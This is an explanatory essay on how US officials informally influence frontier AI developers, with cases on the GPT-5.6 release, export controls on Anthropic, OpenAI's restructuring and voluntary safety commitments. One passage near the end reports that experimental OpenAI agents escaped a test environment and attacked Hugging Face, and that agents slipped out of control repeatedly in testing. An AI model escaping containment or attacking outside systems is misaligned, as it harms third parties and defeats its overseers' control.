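# Government influence on private AI companies and its effect on later regulation

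## What is informal government influence on an AI company?

A government influences a company informally when officials change the company's conduct although no rule or order legally requires the change. Officials may ask for something, negotiate a public promise, write a condition into a contract, or let the company know that refusing will have bad consequences. Formal regulation consists of binding duties, with published terms and legal enforcement, that a legislature sets in a statute or an agency sets in a rule made under one.

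OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 is an example of informal government influence. The National Cyber Director's staff and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both part of the White House, asked the company to offer the model to a small group of customers first. The US government had never asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave access to about 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI shared customer names with the government, which gave feedback.

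OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting the preview at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body inside the US Commerce Department, ran further tests, and OpenAI set the broad release for 9 July. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official responded to press reports of a "green light" by saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right that the law did not require permission, but OpenAI had still waited 13 days.

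### From a request to an order

OpenAI is a frontier AI developer, also called a lab, which means it builds models at or near the highest current level of capability. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as clearly ahead in the United States, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building frontier models. Officials try to change lab governance, the way a developer makes its own binding choices about how it sets up its board, which safety policies it adopts, what uses it permits and when it releases a model. The request over GPT-5.6 concerned only a release decision.

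In a request, the government asks a company to act in a certain way without stating a penalty for refusing. A negotiated promise goes further because the company makes it publicly. Such a promise is usually called a voluntary commitment. The best-known set dates from 2023, when the White House secured commitments from 15 AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) points out that such measures carry no penalty for non-compliance. A company can decline to take part, claim to take part while ignoring the recommendations, follow only some of them, or follow them in ways that outsiders can't check.

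A contract term is legally binding, but only a company that wants the contract has to accept it. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, insisted on using frontier models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wanted to keep a few usage restrictions, which forbid customers to use a model for stated purposes. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an Example* describes the department's demand as central to the rupture between them.

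American lawyers use the word "jawboning" for officials' use of persuasion or threats to press someone to do what no official has legally ordered. Lakier (2026) describes an early case in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*. In the 1960s, critics accused President John F. Kennedy of combining the prospect of antitrust investigations with that of lost Pentagon contracts to hold steel companies to an earlier agreement not to raise prices.

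A company must comply with a legal order. On 12 June 2026, two weeks before OpenAI's preview, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Export controls are laws that restrict the transfer of listed goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. Fortune (2026) reported that the department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including those inside the United States, access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

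That order was clearly not informal influence, but it fits the definition of formal regulation poorly. The government did not disclose its text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, and it addressed a single company. Government actions with legal force usually have published, general terms. In AI they sometimes have not, so "formal" and "informal" do not cover everything a state does to a developer.

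### Why the line is a matter of degree

A request puts more pressure on a company when the official making it could issue an order the next day. The Center for American Progress argues that in the GPT-5.6 episode, OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily but had certainly noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. It sees the export order as now being an implicit threat against every later model.

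That reading is plausible and hard to prove. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had capabilities like those of Mythos. OpenAI's stated reason was that a short restriction was the strongest path to wide availability within weeks. These accounts are compatible, since a company can cooperate sincerely and still know what it might lose by refusing.

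American judges have had to draw the line between persuasion and coercion in free speech cases. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court considered a state commission that blacklisted publications but had no power to impose legal sanctions. The Court held that compliance was "not voluntary" because the party the commission addressed reasonably understood a threat. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a New York financial regulator had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment, whether her message was a threat or an inducement. Judges in such cases look at the official's authority, what the official communicated, and how the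 other party reacted.

Whether these precedents apply to the release of an AI model is a separate legal question, but the same three considerations help describe the GPT-5.6 case. The authority involved makes it look coercive, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had just issued the order against Anthropic, discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. The communication looks mild, because press accounts of the talks mention no threat. OpenAI complied with open reluctance, which fits either description. The episode lies somewhere between a request and a threat, and exactly where depends on conversations that only the participants heard.

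Companies may also agree to requests that officials could not have imposed as rules. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), President Trump set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models and said that it did not create mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that he gave up little, because courts would quickly have blocked a permit scheme with no basis in statute. If so, officials used a request to obtain, for 13 days, something close to what they could not have required through a general rule without Congress.

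Informal influence is not improper in itself. Lakier notes that courts and scholars have always accepted much of it as part of holding office, and that official pressure can make powerful companies respond to public concerns. But she warns that informal pressure is easier to hide than formal action, which makes its scale hard to establish. The cases on record are the ones that somebody leaked, announced or took to court, and quiet compliance probably leaves little trace.

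### Why defence changes the relation

When a defence ministry orders a fighter aircraft, it writes the specification, pays for much of the development and has a large say in who else may buy the aircraft. The manufacturer has few other customers and little influence over how an air force flies it.

Private companies build the best AI models, largely with private money and for a civilian market, and armed forces are one customer among many. This makes it harder for governments to influence developers by attaching conditions to funding. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how the US government steered pharmaceutical companies during Operation Warp Speed, its COVID-19 vaccine programme, by paying billions in advance and tying the money to milestones, regulatory requirements and performance targets. An AI developer that can raise capital elsewhere has less reason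 to accept such conditions.

The same model also serves soldiers and civilians. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to use a classified test to decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same order he told civilian officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain those models for their own defence. OpenAI conceded in its announcement that defensive and offensive activity can look alike at first. A restriction that officials want for national security therefore also affects ordinary customers, and a term that a general wants removed may be part of a policy the developer wrote for all its customers.

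This helps explain why the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became so sharp. Washington Monthly (2026) summarises the department's position as being that private companies have no authority to restrict how the military uses technology in a national security context. Few suppliers would contest that for an aircraft built to order. But Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for mass surveillance of American citizens, or for lethal weapons that choose and attack targets without a human making the final decision, and it regarded both limits as conditions of sale for its own product.

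Each side can hurt the other by withdrawing. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth deemed Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. He also barred companies that do business with the military from commercial activity with Anthropic, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. The Council on Foreign Relations said the most likely legal basis was a procurement law that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from certain contracts without notice or a chance to respond, and with very limited court review. It also reported that private companies had begun to move away from Anthropic's tools.

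Evidence of the state's dependence on the developer is thinner. The Standing's *Federal Retaliation Against Anthropic Over AI-Use Limits (2026)*, from a little-known website, records that Trump gave agencies roughly six months to phase out Anthropic's products and that the military kept using Claude for intelligence and targeting work. Routine procurement may explain part of the six months, but the delay still suggests that the armed forces could not replace the model immediately. *The Closing Window* (2026) also expects AI companies' political and economic power to grow, which could move the balance further towards them.

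### Which parts of the state act

"The government" is rarely a single actor in these episodes. Axios reported that infighting delayed Executive Order 14409 for weeks because officials disagreed about how strict and how mandatory the testing programme should be. It also reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. The bodies below want different things from a developer.

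| Part of the state | What it mainly wants |
|---|---|
| President's office | National leadership in AI, few rules on paper, and freedom to step in case by case |
| Defence ministry | The best models, with no supplier's veto over military use |
| Intelligence agencies | Early knowledge of dangerous capabilities, ahead of hostile states |
| Commerce department | Sales for domestic companies, and control over what reaches foreign rivals |
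| Testing institutes | Access before release, with enough time and information to test properly |
| Legislatures | Authority over the rules, and an answer to voters' worries |
| US states | Protection for their own residents, and room to legislate where Congress has not |
| Courts | A legal basis for what officials do, and the chance to review it |

Some of these aims are compatible. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration believed a slower release would let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments had the model. CAISI's testing served the same purpose. The Global Network Initiative's *Diffuse and Informal Interventions in AI Development* records that Britain's AI Safety Institute had obtained, by agreement, pre-release access to models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind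 and Anthropic.

In other cases, federal and state aims conflict. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that the US Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by the developer xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have temporarily overridden certain state AI laws, which lawyers call federal preemption.

### Two rival claims

The central dispute is about how informal influence affects later law. One claim is that it makes mandatory rules easier to introduce, because officials learn what they can measure and what they should require by testing models and negotiating promises, and companies get used to complying. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* finds this effect even in an order that disclaims licensing, since the order directs agencies to build the benchmark that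 a mandatory regime would need. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues more generally that incentives and purchasing can bring an industry into line before stricter measures arrive. Some companies under pressure have asked for legislation. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that, after the June order, Anthropic said government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process.

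The opposing claim is that informal influence replaces law. A legislature has less reason to act on a problem that somebody already seems to be handling, and companies keep control over what they commit to. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that labs design their own commitments, define the risks and choose the criteria for judging success. It also notes that officials and executives negotiated the 2023 White House commitments without public deliberation or legislative authorisation. Just Security adds that large companies confident of their access to the White House may gain more from influencing how the executive branch uses its discretion than from a comprehensive federal law.

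If informal influence prepared the way for regulation, a later statute would codify the earlier informal practice by borrowing its definitions, thresholds or tests. Officials with testing experience would help to draft the statute, and companies that already complied would stop opposing it. The lessons of the informal practice would also have to reach legislators, and the American record on this is poor so far. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models.

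If the better account is that voluntary promises replace regulation, we would expect bills to stall soon after companies make promises, and legislators to cite those promises as a reason. We would also expect companies to lobby against making their own commitments compulsory, and public demand for regulation to fall when people hear of voluntary measures.

Several kinds of evidence about whether informal influence leads to regulation are less conclusive than they look. One OpenAI executive said the company would push for mandatory evaluation of advanced systems. Just Security reads this as a way for market leaders to borrow the state's legitimacy and keep competitors out, rather than as preparation for regulation. Supporting regulation in general also commits a company to little until a bill would impose burdens on it. Companies often make promises because they expect a law, so a law that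 follows a promise may not have resulted from it. Inaction by Congress is also hard to interpret. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a Congress frozen on AI while the administration took the lead, but the executive may have filled a gap that Congress would have left anyway.

The two claims can also both be true, because they concern different outcomes. An informal practice might make a statute less likely to pass but still supply most of its text if it does pass.

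## What can a government use to influence a company without a new law?

Officials can influence how an AI developer runs its business without a new statute because they already hold many powers that legislatures gave them for other purposes. These powers include buying goods, licensing exports, leasing public land and supervising charities. They differ a good deal in strength and in which of a developer's decisions they affect.

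### Contracts, exports and emergency powers

A government agency chooses its suppliers and writes its terms under procurement law, and no company has a right to a contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Contract terms mostly cover usage restrictions and data handling, but they can also affect how a model answers questions. In Executive Order 14319, signed that month, President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that meet the order's standards for truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, was considering privacy and security standards for companies whose models process government information, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

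Government contract money gives officials little influence over the largest developers. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $47 billion in May 2026, so a full $200 million would be less than 0.5% of its annual revenue. Losing other customers as well would hurt a developer more, and a supply chain risk designation could cause that.

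The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the technology that companies send abroad. A developer that loses permission to export loses foreign customers and possibly the work of its foreign staff, so export controls affect when and to whom it releases a model. The June 2026 order against Anthropic had this effect. Officials can also use export powers to bargain with companies. In August 2025 the chip makers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain sales in China as part of a deal over export licences, although no statute required the payment.

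Officials can also reward companies by helping them export. In July 2025 Trump created a programme to promote American AI systems abroad. Selected companies get faster reviews of export licences, priority for federal credit and help from American officials with foreign governments. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the abrupt removal of America's best models from all foreign use showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision makers. If he is right, officials who threaten companies with export controls also make their offers of export help less valuable.

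The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the strongest power officials hold in reserve. It lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other orders, and lets the government demand information from industry. In October 2023 President Biden used the power to demand information to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety test results. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the act remains available. Nobody knows whether a court would let a president use it to make a developer retrain a model or drop a usage restriction, but a company that refuses a defence contract has to consider that a court might.

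### Access, land and public standing

Developers can learn some facts about a model's dangers only from the government, because those facts are secret. Federal law restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, so a company can't easily test on its own whether a chatbot reveals such secrets. Specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began assessing Anthropic's models in 2024. In August 2025 the company announced a filter it had developed with the agency to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. The government's knowledge therefore affected which safeguards Anthropic put on a public product. According to Just Security, the June 2026 executive order also allows officials to share classified assessments of cyber capabilities with developers "as appropriate". This gives officials something to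 offer a company that submits its models for testing.

Developers mostly buy their chips privately, but they need land, permits and a lot of electricity to run them. In July 2025 the Energy Department named four federal sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the Savannah River site in South Carolina, where it planned to invite companies to build data centres and power plants. The government can write conditions into a lease, as it can into a purchase. Biden's January 2025 order on leasing federal land would have required developers to match their electricity use with new clean power, but Trump revoked it in July. This influence affects where a company builds and how fast it can expand. There is little sign so far that officials have traded land for a change in a company's safety policy.

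A government can invite executives to a summit or praise them in public without a new law. At the G7 summit on 17 June 2026, AI executives talked with Trump about what one OpenAI official described as a global forum for AI standards. On 1 July, while OpenAI was still waiting to release GPT-5.6 widely, Sam Altman publicly proposed a forum of that kind under American leadership, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Meetings like this affect what companies propose and promise in public, and officials may not invite a company they dislike.

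A government can't normally appoint a director of a private company, but an AI developer may recruit former officials to its board. In June 2024 OpenAI gave a board seat to Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the NSA, and he joined the board's safety committee. A government can also appoint company executives as advisers, as the Department of Homeland Security did in April 2024 when it put the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company on an AI safety board. David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, moved to the president's science advisory council in 2026. Such appointments give companies and officials an easy way to reach each other, but it is hard to show that any of them changed a particular decision.

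### A state shareholding

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the US government a 5% stake. The talks were very preliminary, and OpenAI wanted other labs to give similar stakes. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman is understood to have raised the idea with Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would take part.

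A government can take shares in some companies without a new law, but not in others. Lichtenberg reports a Cato Institute estimate that the US administration already holds stakes in about 20 private companies. In August 2025 it took 9.9% of the chip maker Intel under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor production. That act does not cover AI labs, and a similar deal with them would probably require action by Congress, according to Axios. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, notes that an executive order of February 2025 called for a national wealth fund, and OpenAI could reportedly donate shares to start one.

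Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory stake. His bill of 18 June 2026 would impose a one-time tax, paid in shares, on any AI company that sells more than $200 million a year (Roll Call, 2026). The public would own half of each company. A seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block decisions it considered harmful (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Altman told Sanders that he also wanted the public to own equity but could not support 50% (Fortune, 2026). Sacks objected that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government that was already under way.

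A 5% holding would bring few votes, so its main effect would be on the government's incentives. Axios observed that officials would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Quartz reported a concern that a government with a stake would have reason to rescue the company in a crisis and to regulate its safety less strictly until then. Taking shares to gain influence over a developer could therefore make a government less willing to regulate it.

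### How Delaware and California changed OpenAI's structure

Two state officials gained more say over OpenAI's structure than a 5% stake would have given them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, and from 2019 it ran its business through a company the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan to transfer the business to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated mission as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and done charitable work in health care, education and science.

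State attorneys general are the main regulators of American nonprofits, as Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025) explained. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, even those of charities incorporated elsewhere. These powers come from charity law, which doesn't specifically address AI safety. But an objection from either official could have delayed OpenAI's restructuring, which Fortune reported the company had to finish by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank.

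Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review of OpenAI on 9 October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. The Markup (2025) reported in January that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had asked how OpenAI planned to move assets out of the charity. On 9 April a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect those assets, and former employees also wrote to object. OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Ten days later it answered the petition in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), complaining of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus.

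The two offices negotiated the remaining details of control until October. Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, compared that plan with the result in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| Matter | OpenAI's plan, December 2024 | Outcome, October 2025 |
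|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit is a minority shareholder | Nonprofit alone appoints the for-profit's directors, and can remove them |
| Safety and security decisions | Directors balance the mission against shareholders' interests | Directors may consider only the mission |
| Halting a model's release | No power for the nonprofit | The nonprofit's safety committee can do it |
| Independent directors | No requirement | A majority of the for-profit's board |
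| Oversight by attorneys general | Almost none over the business | Advance notice of major changes, and regular meetings |
| Nonprofit's shareholding | Roughly 9–19%, from press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion |

Under the safety terms of the memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit must give the committee an effective right of approval over safety matters. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the for-profit, but he may attend all of its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, a second director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

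Other clauses protect these arrangements against later changes. The for-profit needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or issue new shares with a vote on directors. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission, and he can hire experts at its expense to study the proposal. Senior executives must be available to meet his office every quarter.

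Bonta also got OpenAI to agree to keep both headquarters in California, subject to the directors' legal duties, and to give notice before moving either one. These commitments had little to do with protecting a charity. Altman had assured Bonta about two weeks earlier that the company would stay and expand in the state, according to a Wall Street Journal account that Asianet Newsable summarised.

No statute required AI companies to accept these terms, but OpenAI can't simply drop them as it could a public promise. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree, and a San Francisco court hears disputes over it. The two attorneys general used their general power over charities to create enforceable duties for OpenAI that its competitors don't have.

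Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the for-profit. Not For Private Gain considered the result a substantial improvement on the first plan but still contrary to the charitable mission. It noted that almost the same people sat on both boards, and that the safety committee's powers apparently rested on a document OpenAI had not published. Shareholders can also remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit also gave up its right to govern any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) that OpenAI built.

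Events in the first year partly confirmed these doubts. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at the US government's AI testing institute, to the nonprofit's board on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review by campaigners, counts two directors out of 11 who serve only the nonprofit, which is the minimum. The review also claims that the memorandum requires proper staffing for the safety committee. The signed text has no such clause, but it requires the for-profit to supply the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably requests.

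In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Delaware later served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California sued on 16 November (ABC News, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*). Bonta brought the case under laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas with little beyond public information. OpenAI had promised in the memorandum to keep Bonta's office informed about its operations, but if the allegation about the subpoenas is true, that promise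 did little to help the office when it most needed information.

### Theories of informal power

Bargains like the one with OpenAI are older than the AI industry. In 1997, the legal scholar Lars Noah described them as "administrative arm-twisting", in which an agency threatens a sanction or withholds a benefit to get something it could not order directly. His account predicts that officials will apply pressure when a company needs a discretionary approval, and that some of the concessions will have little to do with the approval's purpose. The clause on OpenAI's headquarters fits this prediction.

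Guy Halfteck's *Legislative Threats* (2008) argues that an industry may change its conduct because a legislator has proposed a costly bill, even if the bill never passes. Unlike the agency arm-twisting Noah describes, a legislative threat would probably also influence companies that need nothing from any agency. Companies would probably lose interest in reform once the bill looked unlikely to pass. Sanders' plan for half-ownership could work this way if investors came to think it might pass.

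Tim Wu made a qualified case for informal pressure in *Agency Threats* (2011). He argued that warning letters, speeches and private meetings suit a fast-changing industry, because an agency that writes a binding rule too early may lock in a mistake. The standard objection is that threats, such as a warning in a private meeting, escape the procedure and court review that apply to binding rules. A US agency that makes a rule usually has to publish a draft, consider comments and give its reasons, and companies can then challenge the rule in court.

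Wu's argument is strongest while officials are still learning about an industry, and it weakens as the industry settles. Unlike the other theories, it therefore implies that threats come first and published rules follow. Of these accounts, his gives the most support to the idea that informal influence helps bring about later regulation. It would be wrong about AI if officials learned a great deal from testing models and still preferred private requests.

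Cheng and Katzke proposed a theory specific to AI in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They thought Washington was unlikely to merge the labs into one government project, because the industry had more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of workers. Instead, they expected officials to add one means of control after another as national security concerns grew, with outright nationalisation as a last resort. The theory predicts steady escalation, whatever a government says about regulation. The Trump administration's record fits this prediction, since it came to office promising to stay out of the industry's way and was intervening company by company within 18 months. It would count against the theory if officials gave up means of control over a long period while models became more dangerous.

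Heath's theory of the "Chokepoint State", published in Just Security in June 2026, explains why companies might welcome official control. It builds on work by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who studied how powerful states control access to crucial points in economic and information networks. Heath argues that the Trump administration organises government around such points so that it can reward allies and punish enemies. Under the June executive order, developers and officials together choose "trusted partners", a term the order does not define, who get new models early. The law firm A&O Shearman quickly advised companies to approach agencies and position themselves for selection.

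Heath, unlike the others, predicts that the leading companies will help build the system and gain from it at the expense of smaller rivals. Anthropic's request for a statutory process in June fits poorly with this prediction, since such a process would limit the discretion that insiders are supposed to enjoy. Heath's theory also explains little about the OpenAI restructuring, where two state officials with no national security role were enforcing charity law. Noah's account explains that case much better.

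### How to tell influence from coincidence

A company that does what officials want may have wanted the same thing already. It may be responding to customers or staff, or its executives may have asked officials to make the request. Evidence about timing, public statements, rivals and later conduct can help distinguish between these explanations, though each kind has weaknesses.

Evidence based on timing is easy to find but also easy to misread. Altman first pitched government stakes to the administration in early 2025, according to The Next Web, so neither Washington's later delay of GPT-5.6 nor Sanders' bill, which came more than a year after the pitch, can explain where the idea came from. The delay may explain why he returned to it. OpenAI's offer of a 5% stake became public days after the delay, which makes it look like an attempt to win the government over, and one investor in both Anthropic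 and OpenAI told Axios that it read as a "political move".

In May 2025 OpenAI credited civic leaders and both attorneys general for its decision to keep the nonprofit in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) likewise attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. Both statements served their speakers' interests, which makes them weaker evidence. OpenAI still needed the officials' consent when it thanked them, and elected officials like to claim results. The December 2024 plan is better evidence because it records what OpenAI wanted before the negotiations had changed anything.

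Comparing a company with rivals that faced no pressure gives some idea of what it would otherwise have done. OpenAI said in its May announcement that Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations. No charity controlled either rival, so OpenAI's first plan would have brought it closer to the usual structure in the industry. The comparison is imperfect because neither rival had started as a charity, and Anthropic had set up its own trust to choose directors.

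A company's conduct after government pressure ends can be the best evidence of whether the pressure influenced it. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public as soon as officials had finished with it, which suggests that it had limited the preview because of them. This test does not work for the restructuring, because the memorandum is still in force. The closest substitute is whether OpenAI does more than the memorandum requires, and it has not done so on the composition of the nonprofit's board.

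This evidence makes it likely that the attorneys general caused OpenAI to keep its nonprofit in control. Petitioners and former employees also pushed for this, but they were asking Bonta to act, so much of their pressure reached OpenAI through his office. The detailed safety terms are easier to attribute to the attorneys general, because Jennings made them a condition of her consent and OpenAI's own plan contains nothing like them.

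## Have AI companies kept the promises they made to governments?

Governments cannot go to court to enforce most of the promises that AI companies have made to them, although California can sue OpenAI over the terms of their memorandum. The companies made one set of promises to the White House in 2023, another to the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a third to President Trump in September 2026. Leading developers have kept many of the promises that outsiders can check, such as publishing a safety policy, but there is little public evidence on whether they have kept the rest. The 2026 promises are too new to judge, because their first deadlines fall on 31 December.

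| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Joint Commitment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 15 companies, and Apple in 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies |
| Main duties | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | Publish a safety framework with limits on acceptable risk | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 | None at signing |
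| Means of checking | None | Companies' own reports | Auditors that the companies hire |

### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed eight commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run a model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Finally, they promised to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

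These promises covered only future models. The July version applied to models more powerful than any already released, and the September version to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues came into force. Nobody withdrew the commitments when Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, but no official was responsible for monitoring them.

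Jennifer Wang and three colleagues made the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted from the commitments, and looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

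The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, only because Palantir gets zero in the first calculation and full marks in the second. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Red-teaming averaged 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). The 92% average for marking AI-generated content is inflated because half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged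 84%.

A company with a low score in this study may have kept its promises without disclosing that it had. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights well and still score zero because it hadn't disclosed how, and it might have good security reasons for not doing so. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company met each of the indicators on weight security, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

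The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the promise. For example, Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also don't measure what companies would have done without the White House. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it might have done anyway because it is good marketing. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the first group's high scores are partly due to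 which companies the White House approached first.

### The Seoul commitments

At the first AI safety summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had also promised governments that officials could test models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access. Three developers did give the institute access, so at least two of them seem to have kept their promise late.

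The promises that companies made in Seoul in May 2024 were easier to check. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text, lists 16 signatories, including Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks, before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to set out the level at which a risk becomes intolerable and what the company would do if a model reached it. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

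The companies also promised to report publicly on how they carried this out, but they could withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They promised to share those details with trusted parties such as their home governments. Under the text, nobody is responsible for judging whether a framework is good enough.

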